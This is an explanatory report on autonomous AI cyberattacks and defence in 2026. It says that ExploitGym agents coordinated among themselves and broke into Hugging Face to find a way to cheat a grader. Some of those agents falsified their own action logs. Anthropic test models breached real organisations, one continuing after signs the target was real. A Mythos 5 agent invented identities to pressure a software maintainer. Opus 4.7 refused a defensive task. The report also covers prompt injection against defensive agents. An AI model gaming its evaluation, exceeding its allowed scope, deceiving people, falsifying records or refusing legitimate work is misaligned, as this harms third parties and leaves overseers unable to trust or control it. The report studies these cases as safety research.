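OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can attack a program through one specified flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 of those agents attacked Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

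No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The task instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and they recognised that the attack was out of scope. The agents took orders from each other, with a few acting as coordinators and dividing up the work. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in.

The agents broke in because they were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Some of the 198 are probably impossible. The agents had found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks, but they believed a grader would read their records and fail them for it, so they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the grader worked. Wijk and colleagues learned that OpenAI had not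 set up any such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

### What the agents reached

The agents started with Hugging Face users' logins that they found exposed on the internet, then found flaws in the company's data-processing system. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. They went from running commands on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also collected logins for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging.

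Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets the company hosts, but the attack ran from reconnaissance to data theft and included initial access, which most of AISI's ranges do not include.

The agents also faced real defenders. Hugging Face's AI-assisted alerts flagged the intrusion, and the company cut the agents off on 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions, the last at 14:14 UTC that day. That was roughly 46 hours after an agent first ran commands on a server, and the agents had administrator-level access for more than a day before the defenders removed them.

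Hugging Face doesn't give the time of the first alert, so the delay could have been in noticing the attack or in responding to it. The attack took place mainly over a weekend, which may have slowed the response. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

The defenders also had some luck when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. By early that day the attack had lost all eleven agents that the investigators' analysis ranked as its main coordinators, and nobody can tell how much further it would have gone if the agents had kept running. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which.

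The agents showed skill at breaking in, and they stole private test material. They wanted it in order to find a general way to fool the grader, but they had not found one by 13 July, when the investigation period ended. OpenAI's statement that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives is therefore true of the theft but not of its purpose.

### How well defended was Hugging Face?

OpenAI concludes that agents can attack "hardened production environments". Elastic, a security company, calls the attack path "familiar". A malicious dataset compromised a server, and stolen logins then gave access to other machines. Elastic sells software that detects such behaviour, so it has a reason to present the attack as ordinary.

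Both descriptions may be partly right. Hugging Face had working detection and people who responded, so it was much better defended than the neglected systems that criminals have mostly attacked with AI. But its business requires it to process files from strangers, and the agents got from one of the servers that did this to several groups of machines. The incident is good evidence that agents can break into a real company with ordinary weaknesses, but weaker evidence that they could break into a fully hardened one.

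### Who noticed

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", but didn't know which model was involved. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, a separate alert led OpenAI to agents that had taken over part of its own research systems. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face logins among files the agents had stored. When they warned Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of these logins after the break-in. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before OpenAI announced its role.

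OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity that responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

Hugging Face inferred from the traces alone that the attack was autonomous, and OpenAI's records later supported this. So a victim can sometimes recognise an autonomous attack without seeing the instructions behind it, though this may be easier with 700 agents than with one.

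The independent investigation also has limits. OpenAI set its scope, which excluded the extent of the break-in, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents read the records. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators caught errors in its analysis. The finding that no person ordered the attack is fairly secure, because it rests on the task instructions and about 1,300 agents' records, but the exact counts are less certain.

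### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had broken into three organisations across six of those runs. In each case, the model was trying to solve a capture-the-flag task. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the model connected to the internet.

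| Model | Runs | What it reached | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | One company's logins and several hundred rows of live data | Continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 systems that ran its malicious software package, then more systems at a security company | Decided it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped once it concluded the target was real |

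These attacks took much less skill than the one on Hugging Face. The models exploited flaws such as weak passwords and pages that required no login. The security company was also an accidental victim, because its scanner automatically installed the package that Mythos 5 had published.

The earliest incident dates from April, but Anthropic didn't find any of them until 24 July. The two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. For most of each run, the models treated their targets as part of the exercise, so they had little reason to hide. Agents behave noisily on test ranges, but such behaviour evidently didn't alert these victims.

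Few of the 141,006 runs would have had any contact with a real system, so six out of 141,006 is not a success rate. The scan of 9,000 targets better shows how this kind of attack works. An agent that will accept any victim can skip almost every organisation it finds and still succeed.

### AISI's agents and the open-source maintainer

AISI had a similar problem between 25 and 28 July, when it ran a challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

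In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team then noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't broken out of anything. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear to have no solution within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

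The case is useful because test ranges usually contain no staff to deceive. It shows that an agent can plan and carry out a campaign to manipulate a particular person without anyone suggesting it, but not that such campaigns work. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success.

### Could an ordinary attacker do the same?

The misconfigured and impossible tasks help explain why agents attacked strangers, but they matter less for judging what the agents can do, because an attacker could simply instruct an agent to attack them. The mistakes in Anthropic's tests also gave its models internet access, which every attacker already has.

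The missing safeguards matter more. Wijk and colleagues think the filters on OpenAI's public models would probably have blocked many of the actions against Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that agents taking ExploitGym became over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and scaffold from a commercial product. This second result applies to agents that nobody has asked to attack outside systems, so it offers little reassurance about people who want such an attack.

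An ordinary attacker would also have lacked the main model, which OpenAI never released. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved less. One of its agents reproduced a known technique and ran commands on a Hugging Face server, but the company's permissions blocked its attempts to see more of the network. However, the unreleased model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which does far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on cyber tests. The ability is therefore unlikely to stay inside one laboratory for long.

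Using many agents also raises the chance of success. If 700 agents each had an independent 1% chance of getting past an obstacle, at least one would almost certainly succeed, and it could then tell the others how. The real benefit is smaller because copies of the same model tend to fail for the same reasons, but the attack did progress in this way. One agent found the working logins and the first flaw, and a different one was the first to run commands on a server.

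This probably wouldn't cost too much for a government or an established criminal group. If each of the 700 agents used 10 million tokens, at the average price AISI paid for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the total would be about $16,000. The 10 million figure is invented, because OpenAI withheld the budgets, and some were far larger than its customers can buy. An attacker could also waste less effort, since these agents spent days on other ways to cheat before they turned to Hugging Face.

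I think the incident shows what an attacker could do with a model this strong that lacks effective safeguards, and that access to such a model is the main thing most attackers lacked in July 2026. Achieving a harmful goal might still take more work. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, thought the agent was exploring what it could do, not trying to break things.

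### The incidents nobody has found

All of these cases are known because somebody noticed them and chose to publish. If Hugging Face hadn't caught the intruders, OpenAI might have taken much longer to connect its agents with the attack, and Anthropic might not have searched its own records. Anthropic's three victims might then still not know about the intrusions.

As with criminal attacks, some break-ins go undiscovered, so the number of known incidents is lower than the true number. But testers have less reason to publicise an agent that reached the internet, tried a few passwords and stopped than one that broke in, so agents may look more successful than they are. Nobody can calculate a success rate against real organisations from the published cases.

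Unlike criminals, though, testers usually keep records that they can search later. Anthropic found its incidents this way, and AISI is auditing its past tests. The method works only if the records are accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the agents whose records they examined had falsified part of their own action logs. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

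## Can AI run defensive operations from start to finish?

AI can now find a flaw in a program, show that it is real and write a working fix without anyone directing the steps. Nobody has published evidence of AI completing a defensive operation, which would mean getting the fix running on every machine that needs it, or removing an intruder and getting the business working again. Most of the remaining steps require either permission or knowledge of the organisation that isn't in its code or logs.

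Defenders have two chains of work. In one, they find a flaw, confirm it, patch it and deploy the patch before an attacker uses the flaw. A model can often do the first three from the code alone. But the software's maintainers have to accept the patch, and each organisation that uses the software has to decide when to install it. At Calder, the invented sensor company, someone would need to know that the production line can stop only on Sundays, and that an old testing machine relies on the behaviour the patch removes.

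The other chain deals with an intruder through detection, investigation, containment and recovery. Here, knowledge of the organisation matters from the start. An agent can't tell from the logs alone whether a sales assistant has a good reason to open the design server. Even if it reaches the right answer, it needs authority to block the assistant's access.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest contest in the first chain was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems analysed open-source software for about 143 hours with no human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them newly written so that models couldn't have seen them in training. A patch earned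 up to six points, compared with up to two for an input that proved the flaw existed, because a fix saves developers more work.

Together, the seven systems in the final found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. A company that ran only one system should expect less than these combined totals.

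DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any scored success as a task, including a correct verdict on a scanner's warning, so $152 is not the average cost of a fix. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. This second figure overstates the cost of a single fix, because several teams often patched the same flaw. The cost of a fix probably lies between the two figures.

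Most of the systems combined language models with fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of inputs until one breaks it. The models wrote small programs that produced inputs in the right format, and the fuzzers tried variations on them. In some systems, the fuzzer also passed back inputs that had reached suspicious code without breaking it, and the model worked out how to trigger the flaw. When Zhang and colleagues later ran fuzzing alone, it found 34 of the 63 flaws. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing alone had missed, often ones that needed a complicated input or were in code the organisers had identified as recently changed.

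To patch a flaw, a model proposed a fix, then conventional tools rebuilt the program, replayed the input that had broken it and usually ran the project's own tests. If the fix failed, the model tried again.

Reliability affected the ranking more than technical skill did. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for second place, largely because its system kept running. The second- and third-placed systems stalled partway through, probably after a project that needed about a terabyte of disk space.

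Automatic checks also let bad patches through. Zhang and colleagues gave the same flaws to two ordinary patching agents. Experts reviewed the patches that passed every automatic test and rejected 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's. Some patches hid the crash without removing its cause, and one made an image library produce the wrong colours. The top two systems in the final did better, with 16–21% of their patches wrong. But if 20% of patches are wrong, a batch of ten has only about an 11% chance of being all correct, so someone still has to review them.

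The contest did not cover deploying patches, which is often the slowest step. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes an official from the American health research agency that co-sponsored the contest as saying that patching a flaw takes 491 days on average in healthcare and 60 to 90 days in other sectors. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, so even eliminating that time would barely shorten the process for a hospital.

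### More findings than people can fix

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched. Models have since improved and now find flaws faster than maintainers can handle them.

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software. By May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, Techzine reports. Outside security firms had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 90.6%. But of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had disclosed, only 75 had a patch. Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

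VulnCheck, a security vendor, counted again five months into the project, when only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer. Anthropic's ledger listed 202 as fixed, 2,096 as reported but not confirmed fixed, and 245 as withdrawn. Confirmed fixes were therefore about 8% of the flaws reported to maintainers and under 1% of all the findings. The true number may be higher, since a maintainer can fix a flaw without telling Anthropic.

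Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds the low number of patches strange and objects that Anthropic won't release the details. VulnCheck and Techzine attribute the low number to a shortage of people to check and fix the flaws. The experience of companies that own their code supports this explanation. CyberScoop reports that Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner that also tested other models, published 26 security notices covering 75 issues at once, compared with its usual fewer than five notices a month. The company employs the engineers who write its fixes and can release them without outside approval, although its customers still have to install them.

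### The UK government's trial

In the UK government's trial of June 2026, which turned up 407 weaknesses in published government code, people stayed involved throughout. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre held weekly hackathons with specialists from AISI and the NCSC. It gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools, and the teams tried quite different designs:

- One team sent each code repository through six AI stages, each of which read and challenged the one before. In one case, the system downgraded a finding after it established that a backup mechanism was in place.
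- Another ran conventional scanners first and gave the ranked results to the models as leads. The models then read the code, looked for ways to combine separate weaknesses into an attack, and checked whether each finding held up.
- A third turned the lessons of an audit of hundreds of services into five reusable sets of instructions for Claude.

The centre concluded that models did best when given narrow jobs inside a structured pipeline. With a good design, many of the leading models scanned code about equally well. A likely reason is that the next stage can check the answer to a narrow question, such as whether an outsider can reach a particular piece of code. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) concludes that models' findings need to be confirmed by fixed, non-AI methods, because the eight models it tested raised so many false alarms.

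Experts divided up the problem and supplied context that the code lacked. In the team that used a six-stage process, a person checked every line before escalating a finding. Departments have since fixed all the critical weaknesses through their existing processes, but the centre warns that models produce findings much faster than people can validate them. The tokens cost about £32 per finding. The centre hasn't published the cost of staff time, which was probably much higher. Staff time also cost much more than tokens when AISI used a model to check its own cloud platform.

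### Investigating an intrusion

The UK trial covered flaws in code, not intrusions. Most evidence about intrusions comes from tests in which a model examines records of a past attack.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 57 tables of security logs from eight simulated attacks on a fictional company. The agent receives an alert and a question about the attack, and searches the logs for the answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong one can earn partial credit if it contains an earlier link in the chain of evidence. GPT-4o averaged 0.293, and SC Media reports that GPT-5 scored 0.562. Claude Opus 4.5 has the highest published score, 0.606. That score includes partial credit, so Opus 4.5 answered at most 61% of the questions correctly.

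*CyberSOCEval*, by Deason, Bali and colleagues (2025) at Meta and CrowdStrike, uses multiple-choice questions in which a model has to select every correct option and no wrong ones. Models correctly answered 23–34% of the questions about malicious software and 43–53% of those about threat reports. Nobody seems to have published scores on either benchmark for models released in 2026, so the published scores probably understate what current models can do.

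Models do much worse when nobody tells them where to look. A benchmark from the security vendor Simbian gives them raw attack records and asks them to find the malicious events. To pass, a model must catch at least half of the events for every type of attacker behaviour. Williams (2026), in *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 came first, but that it found 3.8% of the malicious events on average in a version with five models. Simbian has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models aren't enough, but attacking agents also do worse without hints.

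*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) is a more complete test. It gave 23 models copies of the disks of ten compromised machines, along with alerts from a security product. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions had triggered an alert. The models had to work out what had happened and write a repair plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, scoring 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for its plans, while GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% and 36.0%. On every machine, every model missed at least one problem or failed to plan a repair for one it had found.

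Most of the plans' failures were omissions. A model would stop the malicious program but leave out a step such as blocking the attacker's connection, checking that the service still worked afterwards, or replacing the stolen passwords, which an intruder could use to get back in. Opus 4.7 also refused one of the ten tasks on safety grounds every time, so safeguards can hinder defenders too. Other AI models scored the written plans, and none of the tested models had to carry out its plan.

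There is even less evidence from working security teams. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. One success doesn't show how many false alarms the model raised or how much of the work the staff did. AI also helped Hugging Face detect the July attack, but detection is only the first stage. There seems to be no published trial in which an agent handled a real incident from the first alert to recovery.

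### When the agent contains the wrong machine

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested whether models act at the right time. In each of 40 simulated incidents, an attacker advanced over 15 steps while the model read logs and emails. The model could isolate machines, block web addresses and reset accounts.

| Model | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with a wrong action | Wrong action, when it acted |
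|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

The models identified the real threat whenever they acted, but they usually acted against something harmless as well. Sonnet 4.5 looks much more careful than GPT-5.2 in the third column mostly because it acted less often, as shown in the last column, which is calculated from the other two. The test is small and the models date from late 2025, so the pattern matters more than the exact rates.

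Attackers can also plant text in an email or log to influence the agent that reads it. The most effective kind changed the models' actions in 15–25% of cases, so an attacker might be able to get a company's defensive agent to disconnect a healthy server.

Even a correct decision can have unexpected effects. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), automated defenders that blocked a machine's traffic also blocked its security alerts, so they could no longer see what was happening on it. Users also turned machines back on after the defenders had shut them down. The researchers initially credited the defenders with stopping an attacker that was doing nothing, and noticed the mistake only when a defender that took no action also scored well.

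Some designs try to prevent these mistakes by limiting what the model can decide. In *BlueSTAR*, fixed rules respond first to unambiguous signs of an attack, and a language model then considers what else to do. *PocketAgents* (2026) treats the model's output as untrusted. It carries out an action only if the action passes fixed checks based on facts about the organisation, such as what each machine is for and which connections are normal. People still have to supply those facts and decide what the checks allow.

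### Is defence harder to automate than attack?

AI defence probably doesn't lag behind offence in finding and fixing flaws. The AI Cyber Challenge's systems went from unexamined code to a tested patch without human help about eight months before any model completed AISI's 32-step attack. This comparison makes defence look somewhat better than it is, because the teams built their systems for the contest and the defensive task had fewer steps. But defenders do have advantages in this work, since they have the source code and can test fixes on a copy with nobody fighting back.

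For dealing with intruders, the claim is stronger, mainly because mistakes do more harm. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Calder's systems raise 1,000 alerts a month, of which five are real. An agent that judges 99% of them correctly would still cut off about ten innocent users or machines, twice the number of real intrusions, which may be too many for a defender to accept. An attacking agent that fails 99% of the time would break into about ten companies out of 1,000, which may be plenty for an attacker.

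Attackers also get clearer feedback than defenders. An attacking agent can tell whether a stolen password works, so it knows when to try something else. A defender who sees no suspicious activity may have removed every foothold or missed a well-hidden one, so retrying helps defenders less.

There are two reasons not to take the argument too far. First, the evidence on defence is limited. No results on the investigation tests have been published for Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra, so part of the apparent gap may only reflect older models, and *LLM agents security duality* (2026) notes that fewer benchmarks cover defence than attack. Second, the consequences of a mistake vary. A failed attack is a serious setback if it loses the attacker a hard-won foothold, while a wrong containment action can do little harm.

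Isolating a machine is worthwhile if the chance of a real intrusion, times the loss that isolation would prevent, exceeds the cost of isolating it. If isolation would prevent a $500,000 loss for Calder and isolating a laptop costs $200, the agent should act when the chance is above 0.04%. If isolation means stopping the production line, at a cost of $200,000, the agent should act only when the chance is above 40%. Calder could therefore let an agent isolate laptops on its own but require a person to approve stopping the line.

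That approval takes time, and attackers using tools such as ARTEX can gain privileged access within hours. If the only person who can stop Calder's production line is asleep, a faster investigation won't help much. Calder can fix that without a better model by deciding in advance who may act at night and what the agent may do without them.

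## Why does missing evidence matter for policy?

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated in its summary of real attacks that fully autonomous end-to-end attacks "have not been reported". An official could take this to mean that no such attacks were happening, or only that nobody had noticed one and published an account of it. Waiting to restrict AI models might be reasonable if no such attacks were happening, but it could be a serious mistake if they were happening unnoticed.

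The same summary says more bluntly that AI systems "cannot yet execute them autonomously". This claim about ability rests on experiments in which agents failed to sustain long attacks. The evidence on real attacks came mostly from security firms and AI companies, which choose what to publish. The review covered only evidence published before December 2025, so its evidence was at least two months old when it came out.

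The review acknowledges that test scores can be too high or too low, and that trends in real attacks are hard to attribute to AI. According to one source, the amount of data stolen by ten major ransomware families rose by 92.7%, but the rise could come from AI, better detection or something unrelated. The reviewers thought AI's contribution to this kind of theft was limited.

Governments face what the review calls an "evidence dilemma" because AI's abilities change faster than evidence about their effects arrives. Acting early can lock in rules that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. The review makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves open which error is worse.

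### What had changed by December 2026

The claim about ability is out of date. Models began completing AISI's simulated attack on a company in April 2026, and two have since solved its hardened range. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without human direction, so there is now a documented case of a fully autonomous attack on a real organisation, although nobody intended it.

Business Standard's *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape* describes an extortion attack that Sysdig, a security company, attributed to an AI agent in July 2026. The agent entered through an internet-facing server with a known, unpatched flaw and searched it for logins. It found a storage system that still had its factory-default password, then moved to a separate database server. There it scrambled more than 1,300 configuration records, left a ransom note and wiped entire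 databases.

Sysdig's best evidence that the agent acted without help is its recovery from a failed login. When its new account on the database server failed to log in, the agent tested two explanations at once, rewrote its code and logged in, all within 31 seconds. That is very fast for a person, so probably nobody helped with that step. This episode doesn't show who chose the victim, or whether anyone sent instructions at other times. Sysdig reconstructed the attack from code the agent left behind, so it had no record of the operator's messages.

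If Sysdig is right, this is a real version of the invented attack on a neglected online shop, with several stages, little or no human help and almost no defences to overcome. It is one success out of an unknown number of attempts. Google's analysts still reported no fully autonomous attacks in September, so they either weren't persuaded or used a stricter definition. In November they changed that finding only for the exploitation of flaws that already had fixes.

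The NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. Some breached systems or took services offline. The attackers used familiar flaws and tools, but were faster and more persistent, at low cost. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said there were more attacks in November than in the previous six months, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. Neither statement shows how many attacks ran without human involvement, and the count can also rise because organisations look harder for attacks.

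The sentence from February is therefore no longer true as written, but a narrower claim still holds. Nobody has published evidence of an attacker's AI agent completing a long operation alone against a well-defended organisation.

### How much should silence count?

The less likely investigators are to recognise and publicly report an attack that AI carried out end to end, the weaker a lack of reports is as evidence that no such attacks are happening. Suppose you think there is an even chance that they are happening, and that if they were, investigators would recognise and report them 20% of the time. Out of 100 equally likely versions of the world, 50 have attacks, and 10 of those produce a report. That leaves 90 without a report, of which 40 have attacks. The lack of reports therefore lowers your estimate only from 50% to 44%.

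Suppose attacks have occurred in 50 of 100 equally likely worlds, and investigators would publish a report on them 90% of the time. There would be no published report in 5 of the worlds with attacks and in all 50 without. If no report has been published, the probability that attacks have occurred therefore falls to 5 in 55, or 9%.

In general, if *p* is the probability before you consider the silence and *d* is the chance that an attack would have led to a published report, the probability afterwards is

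*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

| Probability before | After silence, if *d* is 20% | After silence, if *d* is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1% |
| 50% | 44% | 9% |
| 90% | 88% | 47% |

The starting probability that attacks have happened has to come from other evidence, such as capability tests and what is known about attackers' motives. Suppose the tests lead someone to start at 90%, and attacks would have a 90% chance of being reported if they had happened. If no attacks have been reported, that person should still think it about as likely as not that they have happened.

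Nobody knows the true value of *d*, but it seems unlikely to be near 90%. Somebody has to notice the intrusion, work out that AI ran it without a person, and publish the finding. If each step happens 80% of the time, all three happen only 51% of the time. To reach 90% overall, each would have to happen almost 97% of the time. When Anthropic's models accidentally broke into three organisations, the two that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

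A lack of public reports is stronger evidence against frequent attacks than against rare ones. If ten attacks occurred and each had an independent 20% chance of being made public, the chance of hearing about none would be about 11%. If ten attacks and no attacks had seemed equally likely beforehand, the lack of reports would lower the probability of ten to about 10%. But the attacks might not be independent. If one careful group carried out all ten, whatever hid one would probably hide the others.

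Reporting delays also weaken the inference. Symantec captured the instructions of the self-directed agent in the summer of 2026 and published them on 21 October. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 campaign in September 2025 and announced it in November. With delays like these, a review that stopped collecting evidence at the end of November 2025 would have missed many attacks from that autumn, and could not have shown what attackers would do with models released the following spring.

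Published claims need the same treatment, because some are wrong. Suppose a report of an autonomous attack appears 20% of the time when one has occurred and 5% of the time when none has, because someone has mistaken a scripted attack for an autonomous one. A report then raises a 50% probability of such an attack to 80%. If these mistakes happen 15% of the time, it raises the probability only to 57%. The security analyst Michal Wozniak dismissed the account of GTG-1002 as exaggerated and called the attack advanced automation, according to CircleID's *AI System Abused in China-Linked Cyberattack, Says Anthropic*. This dispute matters beyond that case because the more often companies overstate AI's role, the weaker their later announcements are as evidence.

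### Who has the missing evidence?

AI companies' records of what customers asked a model to do are the best evidence of how much a person intervened, but the companies have reasons to keep most of them private. Customers expect confidentiality, details could teach attackers how the company caught them, and every published case is an admission that safeguards failed. CircleID reports that Anthropic declined to name GTG-1002's targets or say what data the attackers might have taken. Withholding those details protected the victims but made the case harder to check.

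Some attackers hide from AI companies by using other people's access, so the companies' records point to an innocent customer. The agent Symantec captured ran on AI services that belonged to other people. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, this gives the operators anonymity and spares them the bills and the risk of an account ban. TechRadar reports that in several cases Mandiant handled, criminals ran up more than $100,000 a day in charges on victims' accounts.

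Victims hold the network logs, if they kept any. A company that has lost data worries about its customers, its regulator and lawsuits, and gains little by telling the public that AI was responsible. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026. It gave support in 337 of these cases and rated 80 of them nationally significant. Its automated warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected compromises. Reports and alerts measure different things, and some of the suspicions will have been wrong, but the gap suggests that many intrusions go unreported.

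Intelligence agencies may have the most complete view, because they can sometimes watch an attacker's machines. They could lose that access if they published what they saw, and they might also want to use the attacker's methods themselves. Governments therefore tend to publish conclusions without the evidence behind them. For example, Burnham has confirmed that attackers used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, but outsiders can't tell from this alone which stages the AI carried out or who was in charge.

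### Developers' thresholds

AI companies restrict models without waiting for field evidence. OpenAI announced in August that, based on its own tests and expert assessments, it couldn't rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. It tightened the isolation of its test environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions. It also paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the decision didn't depend on a real incident involving the model.

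The companies had already taken this approach to the risk of biological weapons. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI added safeguards to two products as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the products could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that further tests would show a dangerous ability. Google DeepMind added protections after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning.

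How much full automation matters depends on the company's rules. Under OpenAI's framework, carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish is one of two ways for a model to reach the Critical threshold. Google DeepMind's first framework, published in May 2024, had a threshold for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with weak security, which is roughly the ability that The Last Ones tests. By September 2025, it had replaced this with one based on how much a model adds to the harm from high-impact attacks. A model that made skilled criminals far more productive could cross that threshold without carrying out an attack on its own. Anthropic's 2025 policy committed the company to keep assessing cyber risk but set no formal threshold. The company still limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in 2026.

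### Laws

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to a briefing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. Its signatories must assess risks including cyber offence, whether or not anyone has used their model in an attack. The code also sets reporting deadlines, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

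California's frontier AI law, SB 53, includes autonomy in its definition of catastrophic risk. As enacted in September 2025, the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. One way a model can create such a risk is by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which includes harm from a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

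In California, a developer's duty to report a disastrous cyberattack can depend on whether a person was supervising the model, which is the fact investigators find hardest to establish. The duty also depends on the size of the harm. If an agent stole the design files of Calder, the invented sensor company, the loss would be far less than $1 billion. Most of the useful evidence about automation will probably come from ordinary breaches like that one, long before a catastrophe.

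These laws also place their duties on the developer, which usually can't see inside the victim's network. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the UK government introduced in November 2025, would instead make incident reporting and patching mandatory for organisations in energy, transport, health and water, according to Expert Insights' *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate*. Those organisations have the logs but usually not the attacker's instructions.

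### The NCSC's advice of 1 December

When AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NCSC had to decide what to tell organisations that had never seen an autonomous attack. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, argued in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

Help Net Security reports that Haigh thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks by themselves. He based this on the security practices the NCSC commonly encounters, evidence that outsiders mostly lack. But he gave no figure, so his claim is consistent with either 1% or 50% of networks. He also expected open-weight models with abilities like Astra's to appear during 2027, and told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably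 out of date.

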